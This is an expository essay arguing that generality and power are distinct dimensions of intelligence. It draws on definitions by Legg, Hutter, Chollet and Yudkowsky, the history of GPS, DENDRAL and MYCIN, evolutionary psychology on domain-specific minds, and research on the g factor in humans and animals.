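# Generality and power as separate dimensions of intelligence

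## What the argument claims

Generality and power are two properties of any system that solves problems, such as an animal, a person, a computer program or natural selection. Generality is the range of domains in which a system can succeed or learn to succeed. A domain is a family of tasks that require much the same knowledge, such as chess or the diagnosis of blood infections. Power is how hard a problem the system can solve within a domain, given a set amount of time, computation, memory, energy and data. For example, a pocket calculator has great power in a single domain, while a ten-year-old child has modest power in many.

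The word "intelligence" usually covers both generality and power. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed ten definitions of human intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, identified two ideas in that definition: skill at particular tasks (achieving goals) and the capacity to adapt to tasks not known in advance (the wide range). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defended his own formula, "efficient cross-domain optimization", in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). Its three parts match the three quantities above: "efficient" refers to resources, "cross-domain" to breadth, and "optimization" to power.

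The argument is that generality and power are different quantities because each occurs without the other. Natural selection works on almost everything, but slowly, while a good diagnostic program is excellent at diagnosis and useless for anything else. This reasoning is sound, but people have drawn conclusions from it that it doesn't support.

### Power depends on a budget, breadth on a standard

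Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on power in another essay, *Optimization* (2008). Take all the outcomes that could have happened, count those at least as good as the one the system reached, by the system's own preferences, and compare:

power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good)

Twenty bits corresponds to hitting a target of about one in a million. For example, a lock might have 1,048,576 combinations, only one of which opens it. A locksmith who can feel the mechanism opens it in five minutes, and a machine that tries one combination a second, in order, opens it within about twelve days. Both have exerted twenty bits. If each had only five minutes, the machine would try 300 combinations and have a roughly one in 3,500 chance of opening the lock. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay concluded that if nobody counts the time and the number of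 attempts, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Legg and Hutter similarly observe that trying a vast number of solutions may eventually work without much intelligence.

Yudkowsky's first remedy was to divide power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that a simple ratio makes little sense, and suggested a production function instead, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. Yudkowsky partly agreed, because a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations has the same ratio as one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion, yet the second is probably the better design. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another when it does better with the same resources, and some pairs can't be ranked.

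Comparisons of power also depend on which resource is held equal. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Patterns and intelligence*, compared Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that he played in the 1990s. Given equal time, the two were roughly even. But Kasparov considered about two moves a second and the machine many millions, so he was by far the stronger player for the same number of positions examined. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, therefore writes performance as Π(τ, A; B), where τ is the task, A is the system and B is a list of limits on computation, memory, samples, time and the use of outside tools, because a statement about power has no definite meaning unless B is specified.

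A claim about breadth, like a claim about power, needs a standard for success and a limit on resources, though people notice this less with breadth. The 2002 message was a reply to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had argued that any general-purpose search method, including evolution, has a kind of general intelligence and merely uses too many resources. Yudkowsky answered that such methods are generic rather than general, because a user can apply them to anything but they usually solve only a tiny fraction of the cases. The disagreement depends on what counts as success. Brute-force search is extremely broad if it only has to reach a solution eventually, but narrow if it has to finish this year.

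A single average score hides the difference between generality and power. Suppose a specialist scores 1 on a tenth of all tasks and 0 on the rest, while a generalist scores 0.1 on every task. Both average 0.1. Majumdar defines a stricter measure, the highest score that a system meets or exceeds on nearly all tasks. If "nearly all" means 95 per cent, the generalist gets 0.1 and the specialist gets 0. This measure still requires weights for the tasks, and different weights could reverse the result. Majumdar concludes that no notion of generality is independent of the weights.

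Some current scales of generality include power in what they measure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces five levels that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed for AI agents. The levels include mastery of a set of related tasks, such as board games, then of several domains, and at the top of all human cognitive tasks. Because the levels count mastered tasks, a system that did everything badly would rank near the bottom, and the scale could not record it as broad and weak.

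### General, universal and human-level

General intelligence is the ability to learn and act well across a very wide range of domains, including unforeseen ones. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) uses a more demanding version, the capacity to acquire competence in any domain "given sufficient time and information". The time condition is loose enough that the lock-picking machine would also have qualified. The paper tightens it by adopting Chollet's emphasis on how efficiently a system acquires skills.

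People often substitute one of two other ideas, universal intelligence or human-level ability, for general intelligence. Legg and Hutter defined universal intelligence as an ideal, performance over all computable environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the far end of a continuum, a limit that no computer can reach and that real systems can only approximate. Human-level ability is a point along that continuum. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI", artificial general intelligence, as shorthand for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They acknowledge that this is a convention, and it is a common one, but it combines breadth and a particular amount of power in one term.

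The convention has two problems. First, humans are not perfectly general. Majumdar points out that they fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for any computer, and there is no agreed set of tasks or budget for defining "human-level". Second, generality does not require solving every problem. An unrestricted class of tasks would include the halting problem (deciding, for any program, whether it will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence does not require success on every task, because it concerns average performance.

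A mind could also be highly general and still weaker than a human's. Besides their ability to learn, humans inherited machinery for walking, throwing stones and outwitting one another. Evolution added general intelligence to an animal that already had this machinery, so every healthy person has both. A differently built mind might be able to learn almost any subject but lack the inherited machinery, or have less memory and speed. It would learn chemistry, law and carpentry slowly, and would not become good at any of them. Nobody has observed such a mind, but its conceptual possibility is enough to show that being general is different from being as able as a human.

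### What a system can do and what it can learn to do

The definition of generality includes the words "or learn to succeed", which raise a second distinction, between what someone can already do and how well they learn. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns faster but can do less, is as intelligent as an adult. Most standard intelligence tests are static, meaning they measure what a person can do at the time of the test, so a clever person with little schooling may do poorly on them. A dynamic test would measure how much a person improves over a series of problems, with feedback after each.

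In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Pei Wang reserves the word "intelligence" for the ability to acquire skills and calls the products "skill" or "expertise". He writes that the two are closely correlated in humans but need not be in general, and that computer science has produced many systems with strong skills and little ability to learn. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an entry on the website If Anyone Builds It, illustrates the difference with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the turns from her house to the hardware store, the grocery and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid the rush hour and perhaps even plan streets for another town.

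It is easy to confuse the generality of a learning algorithm with that of the program it produces. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plays only Go, and Genewein and colleagues class it as superhuman in a single domain. But a variant of the algorithm behind it also learned to play record-breaking chess, so the learning method is more general than the trained program. Genewein and colleagues raise the same caution about the theoretical ideal of universal intelligence. Because that ideal is a learning algorithm, it is fairer to compare it with a language model's design and training procedure than with a finished model, which has already learned from its training data.

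### The argument in steps

With the terms in place, the argument is short.

1. Some systems are broad and weak. Natural selection has produced eyes, wings, enzymes and instincts, at a vast cost in time and material.
2. Some systems are narrow and strong. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, can diagnose blood infections well and do nothing else.
3. If breadth guaranteed power, there would be no systems of the kind in step 1. If power guaranteed breadth, there would be none of the kind in step 2.
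4. So neither property implies the other.

The argument is valid, and it needs only one clear case of each kind. Step 1 is riskier than it seems, because "weak" has to be judged relative to the resources used. Natural selection is formidable if judged only by its products, and Yudkowsky admitted that human engineers could not yet build a butterfly. He still called evolution stupid because of the resources it uses. He argued that if engineers had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, their products would be overwhelmingly superior to biology. Nobody can test that, but the premise needs only the more modest claim that evolution achieves little for each unit of time and material.

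The argument does not rule out a system that is both general and powerful. Similarly, the fact that some tall people run slowly and some short people run fast does not mean that tall sprinters are impossible. Ruling out the combination would take a separate reason, such as a proof that generality and power compete for a scarce resource.

The other inference is that "general intelligence" is an empty term. People usually infer this from the fact that every real system fails at some problems, and conclude that there are only specialists. But the term can apply by degrees. Humans cannot match the best chess programs within the time limits of a game, yet they learn a far greater variety of things than a chess program or a mouse does. A comment under the forum question *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* attributes the human shortfall to the brain's limited computation and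 limited access to its own instincts, rather than to a defect in its general method. That diagnosis is speculative but coherent, which is enough to answer the charge that the term is empty. Majumdar raises a different and better objection, that talk of general intelligence is undefined until the speaker states the tasks, the weights and the budget, but any speaker can meet it by stating them.

### Four meanings of "independent"

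People often summarize the conclusion as the claim that generality and power are independent, which can mean at least four things that require different evidence.

The claim that generality and power are separate may mean that they are different concepts, so that a full description of one does not specify the other. This is true by definition, except that a system with no power in any domain also has no generality, because generality counts the domains in which a system clears some pass mark.

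It may mean that the two can come apart in one system. That is the conclusion of step 4, and examples establish it.

Calling generality and power separate may mean that they are uncorrelated across a population, so that knowing how general a system is does not help predict how powerful it is. Or it may mean that there is no trade-off between them at fixed resources, so that a designer with a set budget could add generality without giving up power. Examples like those in steps 1 and 2 cannot show whether either claim is true.

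| System | Breadth | Power | Resources behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Very wide | Low for what it spends | Billions of years, countless organisms |
| Expert system | One field | High | A computer and the knowledge of specialists |
| Human | Wide, through learning | Moderate to high | One brain, years of learning |
| Calculator | Arithmetic | Very high | A tiny chip, a fraction of a second |

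Evolution and the expert system show that breadth and power can occur separately, and the human shows that a good measure of both can occur together. But four hand-picked cases are almost no evidence of how strongly the two are correlated. A population of a thousand systems could contain 499 that are broad and strong, 499 that are narrow and weak, one that is broad and weak, and one that is narrow and strong. It would include both of the argument's examples, yet the correlation between breadth and power would be 0.996. Pei Wang similarly remarks that skill and learning are closely correlated among humans but have no necessary link in general.

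The table also can't show whether breadth trades off against power, because no two rows have the same computation budget. Finding a correlation between the two wouldn't settle the question either. Systems with more computation could be both broader and more powerful than systems with less, even if breadth reduced power at every given level of computation. Similarly, richer families tend to have both bigger houses and better furniture, though a family with a fixed sum must choose between them.

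*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online essay, uses a toy model to illustrate a trade-off between generality and power. A mind has three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and its overall strength is their product. Suppose that the profiles (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build. Their products are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the specialist is strongest, even though a product favours balanced abilities. This result depends entirely on the assumption about effort. If the same effort could build (15, 15, 15), the product would be 3,375 and the generalist would be strongest. The essay offers the model as a possibility and maintains that general intelligence can exist.

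Whether real resource requirements resemble the first set of numbers or the second depends on how minds and machines work. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, holds that a system with limited computation, facing the kinds of goals and environments that concern humans, needs several specialised kinds of memory, each able to draw on the others when it gets stuck. If he is right, a finite system becomes general through specialised parts, and the resources needed for breadth depend on how much different domains can share those parts.

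## General problem solvers and expert systems, 1957 to 1997

Between the late 1950s and the late 1970s, AI researchers built one program intended for almost any problem and others that matched human specialists in a single field. The general program solved small puzzles, and the specialized ones were of no use outside their fields. Several of the researchers concluded that making a program more general makes it less powerful. But people had written most of the knowledge in these programs by hand, so the conclusion may not apply to a system that learns.

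### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw developed the first version of the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. It grew out of an earlier program that proved theorems in logic. Newell (1963) explained in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* that the core of GPS dealt only with objects, operators that turn one object into another, and differences between objects. It contained nothing about logic, chess or any other subject. To use GPS in a new domain, a programmer had to add a "task environment", which contained the domain's objects and operators, routines for detecting differences, and a table connecting differences to operators.

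GPS used means-ends analysis. It looked for a difference between the current object and the goal, then picked an operator that affects differences of that type. If the operator couldn't be applied to the current object, GPS set a new goal of changing the object so that it could.

One of Newell's examples was to turn the logical expression "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", where the letters stand for any statements. GPS needs sixteen goals in the trace reproduced in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, an online summary of the theory. The main steps are:

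1. R is on the wrong side. GPS applies a rule that swaps the two halves of an "and", which gives "(if not P then Q) and R".
2. The left half contains "if … then", but the target has "or". GPS tries a rule that changes connectives, but the rule doesn't accept an "if … then". Making it fit would be no easier than the original goal, so GPS drops the attempt.
3. Another rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q".
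4. P and Q are in the wrong order. GPS swaps them and reaches the target.

The 1963 version of GPS had only two finished task environments, symbolic logic and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which both groups must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The program's breadth therefore depended on programmers translating each new subject into objects and operators.

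Harder problems were a greater obstacle, because the number of possible sequences of operators multiplies with every step. If ten operators apply at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. If knowledge of the domain lets a program rule out all but two operators at each step, only 4,096 sequences of twelve steps remain. Means-ends analysis relies only on the general rule of reducing differences from the goal, which is sometimes wrong. To solve the river puzzle, someone has to row back to the starting bank, which makes the position look less like the goal.

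GPS was also short of memory. It had about 16,000 words (units of computer memory) of working space, and each goal took up 100 to 150 of them. Even if that space had held nothing else, it could have fit at most about 160 goals before GPS had to move some to auxiliary storage.

Researchers call procedures like means-ends analysis weak methods because they apply to many problems and need little knowledge of the domain, but solve only easy cases quickly. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell increasingly worked on the limitations that kept GPS and his other early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

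### Two versions of the trade-off

In 1969 Newell published an article on ill-structured problems that discussed the relation between generality and power. *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, a later paper that builds on the article, explains that he wanted to treat every problem-solving method as an improvement on "generate and test", which means producing a candidate solution, checking it, and repeating. He used "power" to mean a method's efficiency.

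*On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), by Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, quotes Newell's conclusion that there is "an inverse relationship between the generality of a method and its power". Newell reasoned that each condition added to a problem statement gives a method one more thing to exploit. For example, finding a name in an unsorted list of a million may take a million comparisons. If the list is alphabetical, a method that repeatedly halves it needs about twenty, but that method fails on unsorted lists.

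Feigenbaum had made a related claim in 1968, which the 1971 paper also quotes. He wrote that existing problem-solving programs suggested a kind of "law of nature" in which power falls as breadth of application rises, and power increases with the amount of task-specific information.

Newell's claim is about methods, and part of it follows from logic alone. Any method that works on all lists also works on sorted lists, so the best method for sorted lists can't be worse than the best method for all lists. It may be no better, because some added conditions are useless. Feigenbaum's claim is about whole programs, and it generalised from the few that existed at the time. It is the less secure of the two, because a program can contain more than one method.

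### General and special methods inside DENDRAL

Feigenbaum and his co-authors at Stanford could compare general and specialised methods within one program, Heuristic DENDRAL. Its task was to work out the structure of a molecule from a mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks up a sample with an electron beam and records the masses of the fragments. From these, a chemist has to infer the whole molecule's structure.

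DENDRAL's general methods were a form of generate and test. One part listed the chemically plausible ways to arrange a given set of atoms, and another predicted the spectrum each arrangement would produce. These methods applied to all molecules without rings, but the number of candidates grew very quickly with the size of the molecule. For amines, a family of molecules that contain nitrogen, Feigenbaum and colleagues counted 8 possible structures with four carbon atoms, 1,238 with ten, and 14,715,813 with twenty.

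The group first tried to control the search by checking each partly built molecule against the general theory of mass spectrometry. This failed because the check was too slow to repeat so often. The theory was also most informative about the ends of a molecule, but the program built molecules from the centre outwards.

Rules for particular chemical families worked much better. For amines, the program considered 31 possible arrangements of atoms around the nitrogen, each with its own pattern in the spectrum. It discarded the arrangements that the data contradicted and built only molecules containing one of the remaining arrangements. The amine problems averaged about half a second each. The group estimated that the specialised methods were up to 30,000 times faster than the most general ones on the same kind of problem. They rated the program "a novice, or worse" in the families without such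 rules, which made up most of chemistry.

This is better evidence of a trade-off than a comparison between evolution and an expert system, because both sets of methods were applied to the same problems. But the factor of 30,000 is an estimate, and some of the program's success came from extra data. For the amine with twenty carbon atoms, the mass spectrum alone left 1,284,792 candidates. The program narrowed these to one only when it also had data from a second instrument, which showed the number of methyl groups (carbon atoms with three hydrogens each).

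DENDRAL also shows how a system can combine generality and power even if each of its methods trades one for the other. The program kept its general methods and added specialized rules for some chemical families. A switch selected the rules for the relevant family, or the general methods if there were none. The program could therefore handle every problem the general methods could, with the added power of specialized rules in some families.

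The group presented this as a compromise with the "big switch hypothesis" that a general problem solver is just a collection of specialists with a switch for choosing among them. Its supporters pointed out that people are weak problem solvers outside their specialities, and that a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. In either design, adding a speciality takes memory and somebody's labour, but it doesn't have to weaken the existing ones.

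### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN, which another Stanford group developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Its medical knowledge was in the form of several hundred rules. One of them ran roughly as follows:

*If the organism is gram-positive (it keeps a violet dye), is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is streptococcus.*

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a specialist's estimate of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Certainty factors range from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of its least certain condition. For example, if the laboratory was sure of the dye and the shape but only 0.8 certain about the chains, the conclusion's certainty was 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If a separate rule also supported streptococcus, with a factor of 0.4, MYCIN combined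 the two into 0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56), or about 0.74.

MYCIN chose which rules to use by backward chaining, which means working from a goal back to the evidence:

1. To recommend a drug, MYCIN needs to know which organism is responsible.
2. It finds all the rules that draw a conclusion about the organism's identity, including the streptococcus rule.
3. To use that rule, it needs the result of the dye test, and this becomes its next goal. It asks the doctor for laboratory results, and tries to infer other facts from further rules.
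4. If the organism turns out not to be gram-positive, MYCIN abandons the rule and moves on to the next. Otherwise it checks the shape and the growth pattern, and records its conclusion with a certainty factor.

MYCIN's chaining procedure contains no medical knowledge, just as the core of GPS contains no knowledge of logic. The program's strength came from its rules, and its developers extended it from blood infections to meningitis by adding knowledge about meningitis.

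### The blinded test, and a failure outside the domain

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose the cases, which had to include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident (junior doctor) and a medical student each recommended a treatment from the same written summaries. The humans could consult textbooks and had no time limit. The researchers also included in the comparison the treatment each patient had actually received.

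Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions, which were in a standard format and random order. They didn't know who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
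|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 each (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The result supports the claim that MYCIN performed at about the level of specialists on this task. It is weak evidence that MYCIN outperformed them, since its lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases was a small number, though they mentioned tests on several hundred others. A person had examined each patient and written the summary, so the test covered only part of a doctor's work. Every patient had infectious meningitis, so the test did not measure how MYCIN behaved outside its domain.

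John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) describes how the medical expert system MYCIN would handle a case of cholera. If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die first from loss of fluid, which a doctor would know to replace. MYCIN had rules that linked bacteria to drugs, but no knowledge of how an illness unfolds over time or of what it means for a patient to die.

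MYCIN also relied on its user to decide when to consult it. The opening instructions in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* are written for a user whose patient may have an infection. In *AI's philosophical underpinnings*, Colombano says that expert systems worked on real problems because their builders kept the scope extremely narrow. Colombano, who built one to help astronauts with experiments, calls such systems "fragile" because unexpected inputs could easily lead to wrong results. He adds that an understanding of the limits of one's own knowledge was among the hardest things to build in. A program without this understanding answers as confidently outside its area of knowledge as within it.

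### When the program acquires its own knowledge

If specialists have to dictate every rule, a program that is both broad and strong needs enormous human labour. The DENDRAL group had learned this from its early rules, which a chemist and the programmers worked out together slowly and carefully. In their retrospective *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) describe a strategy of seeking generality by automating the acquisition of specialised knowledge.

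The group had already taken a step in this direction by 1971 with the Planning Rule Generator, a program that derived rules for particular chemical families from a more general theory of how molecules break apart. This program produced the rules behind DENDRAL's amine results. It had thus used general knowledge to produce specialised power, and the rules were quick to use because the program had done the slow reasoning in advance.

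However, the generator worked only for a broad class of molecules without rings or double bonds, so Feigenbaum and his co-authors warned that the trade-off between generality and power might reappear at this higher level. They thought learning might still be the right place to look for generality, since people can acquire new specialities as they need them. *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science* (Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, 1971) describes a related program, Meta-DENDRAL, designed to reason from data to generalisations and organise them into a theory that DENDRAL could use.

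Newell's argument does apply to learning methods. A learner that can safely assume more about its subject has more to exploit, so it should need less data or computation. But a skill acquired less efficiently need not be weaker. A general learner might take longer than a specialised one to discover how amines break apart but still end up with equally good rules, then do the same for infections and chess. It would need enough data, time and memory for all three, so with fixed resources it might still have to choose among them. The programs of this period don't show how severe that constraint is, because the DENDRAL group's experiments in automatic learning stayed within chemistry.

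McCarthy's *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) treated generality as an unsolved problem, not as something researchers could gain by giving up power. He wrote that AI's lack of generality had been obvious in 1958 and still was. One symptom was that a small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting the whole program, starting with its data structures. Another was that nobody knew how to build a general database of common-sense facts, such as facts about moving objects or buying and selling, that any program could use.

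McCarthy credited GPS with being the first system to separate the handling of goals from the particular domain. He thought it had failed as a general problem solver because most problems don't consist of transforming one expression into another, and most useful knowledge doesn't fit into rules for doing so. If he was right, GPS was weak partly because it represented knowledge poorly, so its weakness doesn't show how much power a general system must give up.

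Robin Hanson raised a different possibility in *Is Software Generality Overrated?* (Hanson, 1997), which he posted to an internet mailing list days after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. He had no doubt that software as broad as a human mind would one day be possible, but he thought it might not be worth its price for a long time. A program that does many things runs more slowly and takes longer to write, test and maintain, and people would have to write down a huge stock of common sense for it. The benefits might also be modest, since most people already have more breadth than their jobs allow them to use. If humans kept the general reasoning and gave computers the routine tasks, the boundary between them might move slowly. Hanson also suggested that improvements to human brains might come soon enough that AI would never displace people at general tasks.

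Two of his costs, writing the code and writing down common sense, depend on people putting the knowledge in. Today's language models learn from large collections of text, which replaces much of that work with the cost of training, and a developer can spread that cost over millions of users. Having many users also weakens his argument about benefits. One accountant may have little use for the ability to write poetry or diagnose an illness, but a company can sell the same broad program to accountants, poets and doctors. A broad system may still run more slowly than a small specialist on a task that both can perform, because it may do far more computation.

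## Specialised and general abilities in human and animal minds

MYCIN and DENDRAL got most of their knowledge from people, but an animal has to inherit or learn its knowledge. In the early 1990s the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued that general learning could provide only a small part of this knowledge. They were founders of evolutionary psychology, which explains mental abilities as products of natural selection. In their view, the mind contains many inherited mechanisms, each specialised for a problem that recurred throughout human evolution, such as recognising faces, avoiding predators or choosing a mate. They argued that a mind with only general mechanisms would have been too weak to keep our ancestors alive.

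### The case against a purely general mind

Part of the argument is Newell's point that a narrower problem has more features that a method can exploit. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby and Cosmides gave the example of frogs, which can catch flies with a simple bug detector in the retina because insects share features that objects in general lack.

*Origins of domain specificity* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994) gives three further reasons. One is that success means different things in different domains. Trial and error works only if the learner can recognise an error, and no general rule identifies errors everywhere. For example, avoiding sex with relatives helps an animal pass on its genes, but refusing to help relatives usually does the opposite. An animal that learned to avoid relatives when mating and applied the same rule to helping would do badly.

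Another reason is that nobody can observe some important regularities within one lifetime. Cosmides and Tooby used the biologist W. D. Hamilton's 1964 rule as an example. Natural selection favours helping a relative when C < rB, where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, both measured in reproduction, and r is how closely they are related (one half for full siblings). Suppose a woman would have two fewer children if she helped her brother, and he would have three more. Since 2 is greater than ½ × 3, selection favours refusing. But her brother gains from her help whenever half her cost is less than his benefit, and their mother gains whenever the whole cost is less than the benefit. Both conditions hold here, so both relatives would urge her to help. She could not learn the right rule from her family, and nothing she saw would show her they were wrong. Natural selection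 can still produce the right behaviour, because families that follow the rule leave more descendants over thousands of generations.

The last reason is the combinatorial explosion that also defeated GPS. A hundred yes-or-no choices in a row allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, sequences. A computer that checked a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Tooby and Cosmides imagined a person who picks one of 100 actions every minute. There are a million possible sequences after three minutes and 10¹²⁰ after an hour, nearly all useless or fatal.

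These numbers apply only if a mind must try whole sequences before it learns anything. If each of the hundred yes-or-no choices gave its own sign of success, a hundred trials would be enough. Real problems usually fall somewhere in between. A hunter doesn't find out whether the hunt has succeeded until the end, but fresh tracks show much earlier that he is going the right way.

The three reasons also count only against a mind with nothing but general mechanisms. Cosmides and Tooby accepted that some mechanisms may be general, as long as specialised ones surround them. They pointed out that a mind with both can use every general technique and many specialised ones, which is how DENDRAL worked. On this argument, a lack of specialised knowledge weakens a mind, but a general mechanism does not have to cause that lack.

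Cosmides and Tooby later used harsher wording. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002), they called general methods jacks of all trades that "achieve generality only at the price of broad ineptitude". They meant procedures such as the rules of logic, which apply to any subject because they contain no information about any particular one.

### How a mind could be general anyway

The psychologists Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, agreed that humans could not have evolved as purely general problem solvers. But they thought that inherited motives could make general learning useful. A hungry child tries things that might bring food, and learns that one of them has worked when the hunger ends. The child might cry for a parent, copy someone else or make a plan, and evolution need not have prepared any of these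 solutions.

This answers the point about success well, because inherited motives can define success separately for food, safety and sex while one learning mechanism serves all three. It only partly answers the problem of combinatorial explosion. Knowing the goal doesn't tell the child how to reach it, although partial successes and memories of what worked before help. Motives also don't reveal regularities that take generations to appear. People can discover these by pooling what they know, as biologists did when they worked out the effects of inbreeding, but this became possible only after language and records existed.

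General learning is most useful when conditions change faster than inherited mechanisms can. Chiappe and MacDonald cite pollen evidence that parts of Europe alternated between dense forest and cold, dry steppe over the past million years, with some swings between glacial and warm conditions taking only decades. A fixed rule for finding food in a forest would have been little use on the steppe. They also describe an experiment in which the biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on long strings. Some ravens pulled up some string with the beak, held it down with a foot, and repeated this until they reached the meat. The individual movements may be innate, but ravens had not faced this problem during their evolution, and Heinrich reported that they solved it suddenly, without gradual trial and error.

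In 2002 Cosmides and Tooby distinguished dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which solves new ones. A bison finds grass using mechanisms that every bison has. A !Kung hunter in southern Africa may tip his arrows with poison from the larvae of a local beetle, although no human inherits a mechanism specifically for doing this. Cosmides and Tooby suggested that improvisational intelligence evolved as a bundle of many specialised mechanisms, with others added to handle information that is true only in some places or for a short time.

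A mind made of specialised mechanisms gains breadth as it gains mechanisms, because each one lets it solve another kind of problem. However, mechanisms for problems our ancestors faced cannot alone explain how people learn chess or chemistry. Some mechanisms must also work on unfamiliar material, which is easier to understand if they specialise in a function rather than a subject. A heart is specialised for pumping blood, but it supports running, digestion and sleep. Memory and the ability to form categories could similarly serve every subject a person studies.

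A mechanism that depends on regularities in its domain can also fail outside that domain, as MYCIN did with cholera. Human colour vision corrects for natural changes in light, so a banana looks yellow at noon and at sunset. But under the sodium lamps in some car parks, red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown.

### What the g factor measures

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise these correlations in a single score for each person, called the g factor or "general intelligence". The name makes it sound like a measure of how general a person's mind is. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) report in *The evolution of general intelligence* that the g factor typically explains around 40 per cent of the variation in test performance, and that it predicts school achievement, job performance and even health better than specific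 abilities do.

Correlations and percentages are both easy to misread. If pupils' marks in French and English have a correlation of 0.67, one mark accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation in the other (the square of 0.67), not 67 per cent. A g factor can also explain 40 per cent of the variation in test scores when the correlations between tests are quite weak. If every pair among six tests has a correlation of 0.28, the main component of the scores accounts for 40 per cent of the variation.

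*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that g describes how people in a population differ. If a new teaching method raised everyone's score on every test by ten points, everyone could do more, but the correlations between tests would stay the same, and so would g. If everyone were identical, there would be no differences to correlate and so no g factor, even if each person could learn any subject. A high g score means that someone does better than other people across a set of tests. It doesn't measure how wide a range of things that person can learn, so measuring an individual's generality requires a different method.

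The g factor may not correspond to any single ability, although Burkart and colleagues report that it has an average correlation of 0.72 with working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. They also describe a model by the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues in which mental abilities start out independent and help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books, and reading then enlarges the vocabulary. In this model, every pair of abilities would end up positively correlated without a common cause.

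The correlations show that people who are strong in one area are not usually weak in others. There could still be a trade-off between breadth and strength in a particular area, because better health or schooling, like a bigger computation budget, could hide it by improving every ability at once.

### Do other animals have a g factor?

To look for a general factor (g) in a species, researchers give many individuals the same set of tasks. *A Modular Mind* explains that a general factor is more likely if the same individuals do best on everything, while separate modules are more likely if different individuals excel in different domains. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of g in mice, dogs, non-human primates and some birds. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave a broad set of tasks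 to captive cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. They found a general factor, though it explained only a small part of performance on each task. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) built a similar set of tasks for pigeons, because researchers often give pigeons and primates comparable tests.

Correlations between tasks are often weak. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, reviews three earlier animal experiments in which 8, 6 and 12 out of 15 correlations were below 0.25. Experiments of this sort typically involved fewer than 20 animals, and even with 20, two unrelated tasks will often show a correlation of 0.2 or more in either direction by chance. Factor analysis will also find a leading component in almost any data. With six unrelated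 tasks, the largest component must account for at least a sixth of the variation, and chance patterns in a small sample push it higher.

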